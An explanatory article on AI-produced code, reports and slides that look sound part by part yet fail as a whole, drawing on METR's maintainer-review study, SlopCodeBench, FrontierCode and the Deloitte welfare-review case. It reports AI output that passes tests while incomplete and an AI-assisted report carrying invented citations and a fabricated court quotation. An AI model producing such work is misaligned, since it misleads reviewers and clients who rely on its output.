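# Why AI-produced work can look right in its parts yet fail as a whole, and what this does to human review

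## What does it mean for work to be right in its parts but wrong as a whole?

AI systems now write a good deal of new software, along with reports, slides and designs, and people usually check that work before anyone relies on it. Reviewers often complain that each piece looks competent while the finished thing fails or does not suit its purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from interviews with developers at a large software company. An AI system had written a fix for a reported problem in a mail program. The fix solved the problem but would also have damaged "how everyone views mail like 99% of the time", as the developer put it, and the team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code.

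A person who read the changed lines would have seen a correct repair. Newman and colleagues report that such changes may pass their tests or fix a local issue, but that a reviewer must know the surrounding product to see the harm further on.

A whole-level failure is a fault that a reader can't find by checking any one part alone, because it lies in how the parts of a work fit together or fit its purpose and surroundings. A part can be a function or a file in software, a paragraph or a table in a report, or a single slide in a deck. A wrong formula is an ordinary fault, because a careful reader can find it without looking anywhere else. The mail fault was a whole-level failure, because the problem was in how the repair fit with the rest of the product.

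### Four forms

Crowding means too many elements, each defensible. A developer at the web company Spatie spent two days reviewing a customer-support product whose entire front end (the part users see) was written by AI. The review, *Locally great, globally drifting*, describes one component that had grown to take 17 inputs. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who had met the same habit on a smaller scale, where AI adds code for needs nobody has yet and authors, when a reviewer asks, often say they didn't mean to include it.

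Inconsistency means parts contradict or duplicate each other. The Spatie product had three ways of showing that a list was empty, and one file used all three. It also had two copies of the function that turns a time into a phrase, one of which printed "Just now" and the other "just now". The product worked, and the company was using it. Most files were also good on their own: "Open a random file in isolation and you'd mostly nod."

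Misfit means that the work ignores its purpose or surroundings. *Navigating a CL in review*, Google's guide for its reviewers (a CL, or changelist, is a proposed change), gives the example of a developer who did good work on a component that the team is removing. The guide advises the reviewer to thank the developer and refuse the change. The mail fix is also a misfit.

Omission means that something needed is missing. *Contract-Coding* (2026) examined programs built by several commercial AI coding tools and found that one tool, Trae, wrote elaborate code to track a game's state but never called it from the game's main loop. Omissions are hard to catch when checking part by part, because there is no line to read. Work with omissions can also score well. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) used the coding tool Cursor to generate ten large projects, which averaged 91% functional correctness,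 yet human evaluators still found requirements that were missing or half built. An automated check of the same projects found 383 cases of duplicated code, 28% of all the design issues it flagged.

### How two sound changes break each other

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on one program at the same time, includes a small example. A program has a helper function, wrap1, that puts brackets around a value. Task A is to add a function, f1, that applies wrap1 to each item in a list. Given 1 and 2, f1 correctly returns [1],[2]. Task B is to rename wrap1 to bracket1 without changing its behavior, and this also works.

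The two changes touch different lines, so git, the tool that combines them, reports no conflict. But f1 now calls a function by a name that no longer exists, and the program stops with an error. A reviewer of task A would have seen a call to a real function and a reviewer of task B would have seen a tidy rename, so neither would have found a fault in the lines under review. When the agent on task A received a message about the rename, it used the new name and the combined code passed.

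This fault is one of the easier ones to catch, because the program crashes as soon as anyone runs f1. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) sorts collisions between pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, submitted for others to review) into three layers. In the first, two changes edit the same lines, and the tool that combines them reports a conflict. In the second, the changes combine as text, but the resulting program fails to compile or fails an automatic check of its structure. In the third, the changes combine and compile but rest on contradictory assumptions about what the program does when it runs, and none of these checks detects the collision.

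A merge tool can report no conflicts even when work has been lost. In one trial from *CooperBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents cooperate, one agent rewrote a section of a file in which its partner had added two functions. The agent expected the changes to "combine cleanly", and the tool reported a clean merge, but the partner's functions were missing from the result.

### Why sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole

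A work with many parts has far more pairs of parts. Suppose it has 20 parts, each of which is right with probability 0.99. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. But those 20 parts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair fits together with probability 0.99, the chance that all the pairs fit is 0.99^190, or about 15%.

Each pair would have to fit with a probability of about 0.999, an error rate roughly a tenth of that for the parts, for the chance that all the pairs fit to reach the 82% chance that all the parts are right. With 40 parts, the chance that every part is right falls to 67%, and the chance that all 780 pairs fit is about one in 2,500 if each pair fits with a probability of 0.99.

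The calculation assumes for simplicity that faults are independent, but real faults cluster. Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, studied 16 open-source projects and found that only 16–17% of the modules in a project held any identified fault, although most versions of the software had several faults at once. If one pair in a hundred is bad, 190 pairs contain 1.9 bad ones on average with or without clustering, but with clustering more works have none and the rest have more. The calculation also overstates the risk because most pairs of parts in a well-designed work never interact, and engineers try to keep it that way. But it leaves out faults that need three parts to appear, as well as the fit between the work and its purpose.

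Taken literally, the example puts about nine faults in ten between parts rather than inside them (1.9 bad pairs against 0.2 bad parts). The share was lower in a real system that Perry and Stieg (1992) describe in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*. They surveyed the developers of an AT&T system of at least a million lines, all written by people, and classed 49% of the design and coding faults as interface faults, which involve something a module uses but does not contain. Two earlier studies they cite found 39% and 68%. Interface faults also took somewhat more effort to fix, and the most common underlying cause across all the faults was an incomplete or missing design. The survey was voluntary, nobody could check the answers, and Perry and Stieg call their own division of the faults rough. Even so, a share near half is a serious problem for anyone who reads a system one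 module at a time.

The arithmetic holds for anything made of parts, including reports and slide decks. The fault counts come from software, so applying them to other work is an argument by analogy. Outside software, people call part of the problem "workslop", a term coined in 2025 for AI-generated work content that looks finished but does not advance the task.

### How code review works

Software teams have a regular checkpoint where someone could catch a bad fit. The author, meaning whoever submits the work even if AI wrote it, opens a pull request. Automated tests then check that the proposed code gives the expected results in chosen cases. One or more reviewers, selected by the author or a tool, read the change on a screen that shows mostly the lines the author has added or removed. They comment on particular lines, and the author replies and revises. The reviewers then either turn the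 change down or accept it, in which case someone merges it into the shared code.

In the 1970s, teams reviewed code together in long meetings, going through it line by line. These inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule, so most organizations switched to having each reviewer read the code alone, when time allows.

Good review practice already includes judging the whole. Google tells reviewers in its guide to ask first whether the change makes sense, then to read its most important part and judge the design, and then to go through the remaining files. Google also requires three kinds of approval for any change, according to its book chapter on the review process. Two of them check correctness and fit separately: an engineer confirms that the code is correct and does what the author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the code belongs there.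 The mail fix could have passed the first check and failed the second.

Teams review code for several reasons. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they did it. Finding defects was the main reason for 44% of them, and improving the code, such as its readability and consistency, was the main reason for 39%. Smaller groups mainly wanted to find better solutions or to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Managers who mentioned defects meant design errors as well as logic errors.

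Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 78 of them, or 14%, concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logic, such as a wrong condition in a single statement, and six were about high-level issues, which is about 1% of all comments. The count doesn't measure how many high-level faults the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. But some developers complained in interviews that their colleagues looked only for easy errors, and the programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding of a change. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), traditional review systems do not show which other parts of a program depend on the changed code, so reviewers rely on intuition and whatever they happen to know.

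### People's work fails this way too

Bacchelli and Bird gathered their data years before AI wrote code at any scale, and this kind of failure is older still. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe trying to build a system for software designers from four existing pieces: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two mechanisms that let programs communicate. Other developers had already used each piece successfully. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting system needed about three minutes to start.

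Nearly all the trouble came from unwritten assumptions, built into the pieces, about their surroundings. One of the worst was about which piece controlled the order in which things happened. In a follow-up also called *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) stress that they were competent programmers, had the source code, and used every piece as advertised. They expected the problem to last because developers were by then combining far more ready-made pieces.

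AI may not do worse on every count. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication in human-written files than in AI-generated ones. Almost all the difference came from code that people had repeated across files, which is inconsistency in the sense used above. The sampling may have exaggerated the gap, because the researchers matched each AI sample with up to two human ones, which gave the human files more chances to resemble each other. The difference remained after a further check, however.

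So the existence of whole-level failures in AI work doesn't show whether AI makes them more frequent or harder to see, which are separate questions. The same measurement study found that AI-generated files contain a larger share of explanatory comments than human-written files do. If reviewers take such comments as a sign of care, they may more easily miss parts that don't fit together, even where this problem is no more common than before.

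## How often does AI code pass its tests but fail a maintainer's review?

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge AI-written changes that already passed the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026; PRs are pull requests, and main is the shared code), METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of such changes, even after adjusting for the sound human work they also reject.

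### How the study worked

METR took the AI changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives the description and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and writes a fix. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should keep passing, so the grading already checks for some damage elsewhere in the project.

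Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one was from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one was from pytest (a testing tool). The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged long before, and did not tell the maintainers which changes these were.

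The maintainers worked on GitHub, where these projects normally review code, and METR asked them to review as usual, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the changes, a concession to the AI systems, which had not been instructed to write any.

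### Adjusting for disagreement between reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. Most of the rejected changes came close to being accepted. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to something they would merge.

METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's work 34% of the time, the model scored 34/68, or 50%. A change that failed the tests counted as a rejection.

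On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%. So maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human changes.

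METR's error margins don't account for uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate could score anywhere from 42% to 62%. Even if the true rate were 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were simply too strict. Even when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were only about half their test scores. According to METR's analysis of the order of the reviews, maintainers did not become harsher or more lenient after seeing several attempts at the same problem.

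Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI has warned that the tests in such benchmarks are sometimes too strict, because they check for one particular fix and can fail a different one that works. If that happened often, METR would have undercounted good AI work. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. METR did not choose these changes at random, but the reviews give little sign that overly strict tests distorted the result.

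### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainer gave a main reason for each refusal. The most serious was that the change failed at its core function, because it did not solve the problem or had bugs. Some changes solved the problem but broke other code in the project. Others worked but had code quality problems, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions.

The reasons for failure varied between models. Claude Opus 4 did little better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that many of the rejections were for changes that did not fix the underlying problem, so maintainers' taste does not explain the whole gap.

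This also means that METR's figure is not a count of whole-level failures. A change that breaks other code or is inconsistent with the project's conventions is a whole-level failure, but a bug in the fix itself may be an ordinary fault that the tests missed. The figure also leaves out any whole-level failures that the maintainers missed. The changes were small too, with the human versions altering about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for parts to clash.

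### The 2025 forerunner

METR had tried the comparison on a smaller scale in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, one per task, and looked for five kinds of failure. They judged that none of the 15 was ready to merge.

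| Kind of failure | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in core function, failures were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that didn't. Passing was therefore little evidence that the rest of the work was good, although four changes are far too few to be sure. Each failure might be quick to fix, but every change had at least three. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

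The researchers were not maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. The 2026 study corrected both weaknesses. It also did not count missing tests as a failure, though they were the most common problem among the changes that passed their tests in the 2025 study. This may be part of why its results were less bleak.

METR took the 18 tasks from an experiment in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and suggested that the unfinished work helped explain the slowdown. The slowdown result is now out of date, since METR said in its February 2026 progress report that newer models appear to speed developers up.

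### What METR does not claim

The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise their changes after review. METR claims that someone who reads a 60% test score as "solves 60% of real problems" will overestimate how useful the system is without further help. It does not claim that AI systems are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

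The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, and they came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Maintainers may have recognized some human changes because those were already in their projects, or guessed from the style that an AI had written some of the code. Either could have made the gap look larger than it is.

METR also found that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, because test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance. It calls this weak evidence. The trend rests on five models and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened in Sphinx and pytest but appeared to narrow in scikit-learn.

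The blog Entropic Thoughts went further, inferring from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted the merge rates slightly better than a rising one. But a flat line will often predict better when there are too few points to estimate a slope reliably. The size of the gap is much better established than whether it is growing or shrinking.

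### What is known about newer models

The newest model in METR's study is now more than a year old, and test scores have since risen close to the maximum. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, listed Claude Fable 5 at 95% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. A score that high could mean that the gap between passing tests and passing review has closed, or only that the tests are no longer useful for comparing models.

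The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They also listed what they would require before merging a solution. Besides correct behavior, these requirements can include changing only what is necessary and following the project's conventions. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential for merging. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points.

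Such requirements can catch problems that tests miss. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

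In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next best model 28.6%. The new version has larger tasks and more hard stops, and it puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in a sibling piece of code, a good solution fixes both, and fixing only the first is an error of omission.

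These scores show that even the best models often fall short of what maintainers ask for, but they can't replace METR's figure of 24 points. A low score may come from code that doesn't work, and Cognition doesn't report how many solutions pass the tests and fail only the other requirements. An AI model, rather than a maintainer, judges many of the quality requirements. The scores also have no equivalent of METR's 68% adjustment, and the standard may be stricter than the one maintainers apply, since the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, although its own model, SWE-2, ranked sixth of the eight it listed.

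The share of AI changes that real projects merge is a poor test of quality, because a high share can reflect either good code or a lack of review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 AI-written fixes for slow code and found that projects had merged 57% of them. But in many cases the person who ran the agent also accepted its work. Of 306 such fixes, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges had no written comment from a person. In one case, a project's owner merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it.

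Defect counts from companies that sell review tools are even weaker evidence. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, published a comparison based on 470 pull requests. The company benefits if AI code appears to need more checking, and a defect count doesn't show how many of the changes a maintainer would have rejected.

### What happens when AI keeps building on its own code

All of these studies judge one change at a time, but duplication and poor structure can build up over many changes that each look acceptable when they arrive. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

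One problem asks for a tool that searches code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into its first version can pass the first stage, but it will have to rewrite much of the program later. A reviewer who saw only the first version would have no failing test as evidence of the problem.

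Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths, a standard measure called cyclomatic complexity, by the square root of its length in lines.

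Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200. Each small one has a weight of 4 × √25 = 20, for a total of 200. Erosion is the large function's share of the total weight, 200/400, or 0.5. If the next feature goes into the large function, erosion rises, even if every new line is correct.

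Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of a shared helper. Across the runs, duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Someone checking the code line by line would have found it about as good at the end as at the start, because the decay was mostly repetition between parts.

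The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so decay is common in people's work too, though at about a fifth of the agents' rate per step. This comparison of speed is rougher than the comparison of levels, because an agent's step adds a whole set of features to a young program, while a human step is a sampled commit (a saved set of changes), often in a mature one.

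Whether this decay matters depends partly on who maintains the code. METR suggested in 2025 that human standards of tidiness might matter less once AI systems do the maintenance, though it thought this somewhat unlikely. In *SlopCodeBench*, as the agents' programs grew, the share of stages at which they passed even the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Poor structure may hurt AI systems too, which would explain these results, but later stages may also be harder in themselves, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

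Instructions reduced the level of decay in the code more than they slowed its growth. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. Of the three models tested this way, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved from start to finish.

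Later models have made uneven progress. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark, and its results page, *SlopCode Bench*, lists GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting with a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average. Its erosion was 0.56, well above the human figure, and it passed every test at only 16.3% of the stages. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, at the same setting, had lower erosion, at 0.50 and 0.47, but their code was more verbose. The best of these models write less redundant code than models did a year ago, but they still put too much of a program's logic into a few large functions.

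## What does the pattern look like in reports, slides and interfaces?

Reports, slides and screens have no automated tests, and they rarely go through a recorded review as pull requests do, so it would be hard to repeat METR's comparison for them. The evidence comes from individual cases, surveys and a few benchmarks, and it often mixes failures of the work as a whole with factual errors.

### A crowded search screen

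In *Deus UX Machina*, the designer margaretamade reviewed an intranet (a company's internal website) that margaretamade's boss had built with AI. One screen helps customer-service staff look up customers, orders, products and districts. The row of buttons above the results has All, one button for each kind of record, and Ask AI.

Each button is easy to justify. The Customers button is there because staff often need to find a customer, All because they sometimes want to search everything at once, and Ask AI because some prefer to ask a question in plain words.

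A search under All returned 40 results, 10 of them customers. The designer expected the Customers button to narrow the list to those 10. Instead, the button required a new search with a different kind of term, and going back to All cleared the original search.

Customers is a separate search, and users might well recognize it as one if it stood alone, but beside a button called All it looks like a filter. Ask AI also looks like a filter, although it does something else entirely. The designer wondered why anyone would use the search if Ask AI does the same job as All. Someone who wants one customer's record could plausibly start with any of the three, and nothing on the screen shows which is best.

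The table compares what would pass a check of each element with what a user runs into. The last two rows come from the intranet's menus.

| Element | Checked alone | In use |
|---|---|---|
| All button | Clear label, returns every kind of record | Makes the buttons beside it look like filters |
| Customers button | Clear label, opens a customer search | Demands a new search instead of narrowing the results |
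| Ask AI button | Clear label, plausible function | Looks like another kind of record |
| Two links called "Lab" | Each one opens a page | The same name leads to two different places |
| Menu on each screen | Names sections of the site | Knowledge Assistant is first on one screen and last on another, where Tools is missing |

A reviewer would notice the faults in the menus only by clicking both Lab links and comparing two screens side by side. For the search screen, the designer suggested showing only a search box at first and offering filters once there are results. That solves the problem mostly by removing things from the screen, a solution that a reviewer checking one button at a time would be unlikely to think of.

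This is one designer's judgment and wasn't tested on users. The designer also blamed much of the problem on the boss's inexperience and thought a skilled person might have got a good result from the same AI. The usability expert Nielsen (2026) reports in *UX Roundup* that AI does well at interface design compared with human designers. The intranet therefore illustrates crowding but isn't evidence that AI-built screens are worse on average.

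An interface can also be uncluttered and still not suit its product. In Built In's *AI Makes Bad Design Look Good Enough*, a designer describes reviewing more than a dozen subscription software products in a year and being unable to tell them apart without the brief. The menus, layout and wording were all competent, but "none of it is specific to anything". A reviewer who sees only one of these products is unlikely to notice the sameness, because it shows only when products are compared.

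### Slide decks

Researchers who build slide generators have started to score whole slides as well as their parts. *SlideGen* (2025) introduced geometry-aware density, a measure of how cluttered, sparse or fragmented a slide's layout is. Its scores closely match people's judgments. But it measures only layout, so a well-balanced slide could score highly even if it made the wrong point.

*SlideLab* (2026), which turns scientific papers into slides, separates errors on individual slides from errors in the deck. It counts unsupported claims and invented or illegible figures slide by slide, and problems of flow across the deck, such as a missing conclusion or results that appear before the method. The overall score weights six measures equally, and only two, flow and coverage of the paper's key points, concern the whole deck. A deck in the wrong order can therefore recover much of the lost score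 if its individual slides are clean.

AI-generated slides can work well in lectures. In *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), an instructor mixed ten AI-generated segments into five weeks of lectures. Students rated the quality of the AI segments 5.1 out of 7 on average. They also guessed who had made the segments, on a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 7 (definitely AI), and their average answer was 3.8, close to the midpoint. Students were somewhat less likely to attribute a segment to AI when they rated its quality higher (correlation −0.33).

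But the students saw the slides only after the researchers had matched them to the instructor's visual style and fixed formatting problems. The instructor could also delete content, including whole slides. The adjustments took little effort, and making them helped the instructor get to know the slides. The study is good evidence that AI slides can satisfy an audience after someone who knows the course has adapted them to it, but it can't show how well the slides would have done without that step.

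### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for penalizing welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade news site. The department published the 237-page report on its website in July 2025.

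Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. He concluded that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the title gives the price in US dollars). Accounting Times reports that Rudge found over a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He alerted the press.

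Letters that DEWR later released include a journalist's list of errors from August 22. Crawford had confirmed that two works the report cited under her name did not exist, and the report relied on one of them on five pages. An article by another scholar, Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, it also used the article to support a design principle, although Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli describes.

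Deloitte told the government that its staff had used AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had first described the errors as poorly transcribed references, without mentioning AI. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte did. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

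Most of the known errors in this case were false facts, although people often cite it as an example of AI work that looks good and fails. Anyone could have discovered that a cited book didn't exist by looking up its footnote in a library catalog, without reading the rest of the report. Failures of structure need a different check, because a reader could confirm every footnote in a report and still not notice that its recommendations don't follow from its findings.

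The Carney citation falls between the two. A catalog search would have exposed the wrong title, but the reference would have passed that search once the title was corrected. Only a reader who knew both the article and the argument the report used it for could have seen that the article did not support the claim.

Deloitte reviewed the report again and issued a corrected version in September. It changed the references, the summary of the court case and some of the wording, and said that the findings and recommendations still stood. The notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Neither the corrected footnotes nor the errors on the journalist's list show whether the report's argument is coherent, so the case is weak evidence about structure.

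### Do long documents stay consistent?

AI can also damage a document that was sound to begin with. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They told each model to make an edit and then undo it. In one task, the model split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the two versions.

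After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%. The damage was easy to underestimate early on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, had lost or corrupted about 3% of the content after the first round trip and 19% after the tenth. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip, but by the end they retained 48% and 64% of the original content, respectively.

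There were usually few errors, but they were severe. If an entry disappears from a set of accounts, the remaining entries can all be correct, and someone who reads only the new version may notice nothing wrong. The surest way to find the omission is to compare the new version with the old one. This is a different check from looking up a footnote or judging whether an argument makes sense.

Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it almost perfectly, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Findings from software may therefore overstate how reliably AI does this kind of editing on other documents. But the experiment tested repeated editing with nobody correcting mistakes along the way, so it is weak evidence of how well AI writes a new document. Newer models have since replaced the three that did best. Giving four of the models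 basic tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help, but Laban and colleagues used a simple setup and expected that better ones were possible.

A long story tests consistency in new writing because its author must keep to many facts about people, places and times. *ConWriter* (2026) found that strong models still contradict themselves in long stories. Longer stories usually had more contradictions for the same amount of text, but some models had a lower rate in stories four times as long.

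The exceptions suggest that, for at least some models, the rate of contradictions rises less with length than the pair calculation in the first section predicts. Four times as many parts make about 16 times as many pairs, so the rate should be about four times as high. The rise may be smaller because most facts in a story have little to do with one another. Even at a constant rate, a longer story has more contradictions in total, and a reader has to remember more of it to catch them. A report might have fewer facts that must agree with one another than a novel, or more, so these results apply to business documents only by analogy.

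### Is AI text slower to read?

If AI prose were hard to read, that might explain some of the complaints about it. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, October 2026) compared 496 human-written news articles with versions rewritten by GPT-5.6 Terra, which was told to keep all the facts and add none.

The researchers trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements and used it to predict how long a reader would spend on each word, rather than having people read the articles for the experiment.

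| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |

Within each pair, total reading time fell by 1.2% on average, while time per word rose by 1.6%. The AI used longer and rarer words, which tend to slow readers down, but put them where readers could more easily predict them, which tends to speed readers up.

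Both differences are tiny. When Cekini and colleagues tested their model against real readers, its typical error for a passage was 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, over four times the gap it predicted between human and AI text. Averaging over hundreds of articles removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error in the model's predictions for AI prose. Such an error remains possible because the model was trained on newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries and an Agatha Christie novel.

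The experiment also leaves out most of what people dislike about AI documents. The AI couldn't pad the articles because it had to keep to the original facts. The prediction model processed each paragraph separately, so contradictions between paragraphs could not have affected the result. The experiment does suggest that AI sentences are about as quick to read as human ones. If people lose hours to AI documents, they probably lose them working out what a document is for, whether it is right and what to do about it.

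### The workslop survey

In August and September 2025, BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", their term for poor AI-generated work. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% had received some in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. Based on respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per recipient and more than $9 million a year for a large organization. Among respondents who used AI at work, 18% admitted to sending workslop themselves.

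BetterUp sells workplace coaching, and its page on the survey, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, presents these numbers next to a pitch for a product meant to turn AI spending into better performance. The page gives $186 as the monthly cost per employee and $9 million as the annual cost for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be about $22 million a year. Forty percent of that is $8.9 million, so the $186 seems to apply only to the workers who receive workslop.

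All of these figures depend on what people remembered and estimated. *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, by the economist Collins (2025), gives the survey's wording. Respondents were asked about work they believed to be AI-generated that looks complete but is unhelpful, low in quality "and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". According to the question, such work might also be too long, hard to read or fancy.

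A respondent who said yes could therefore have received a deck with no main point, a report with false figures, an email in an irritating style, or something dull that a colleague had written without AI. The survey may also have missed cases, because respondents could not report faulty work that had convinced them. These errors push the 40% in opposite directions, and the survey gives no way to tell which is larger.

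Collins mainly objects that the survey has nothing to compare workslop with. People sent each other bad memos and slides long before AI, and those who now send careless AI work might otherwise have sent careless work of their own, which could have been worse. The survey also didn't cover good AI work or the time it saved. Collins concludes that it "hasn't measured productivity destruction at all". This is a fair criticism of the $9 million figure, which is a gross cost, but it does less to weaken the more modest finding that many workers receive work they consider polished and useless.

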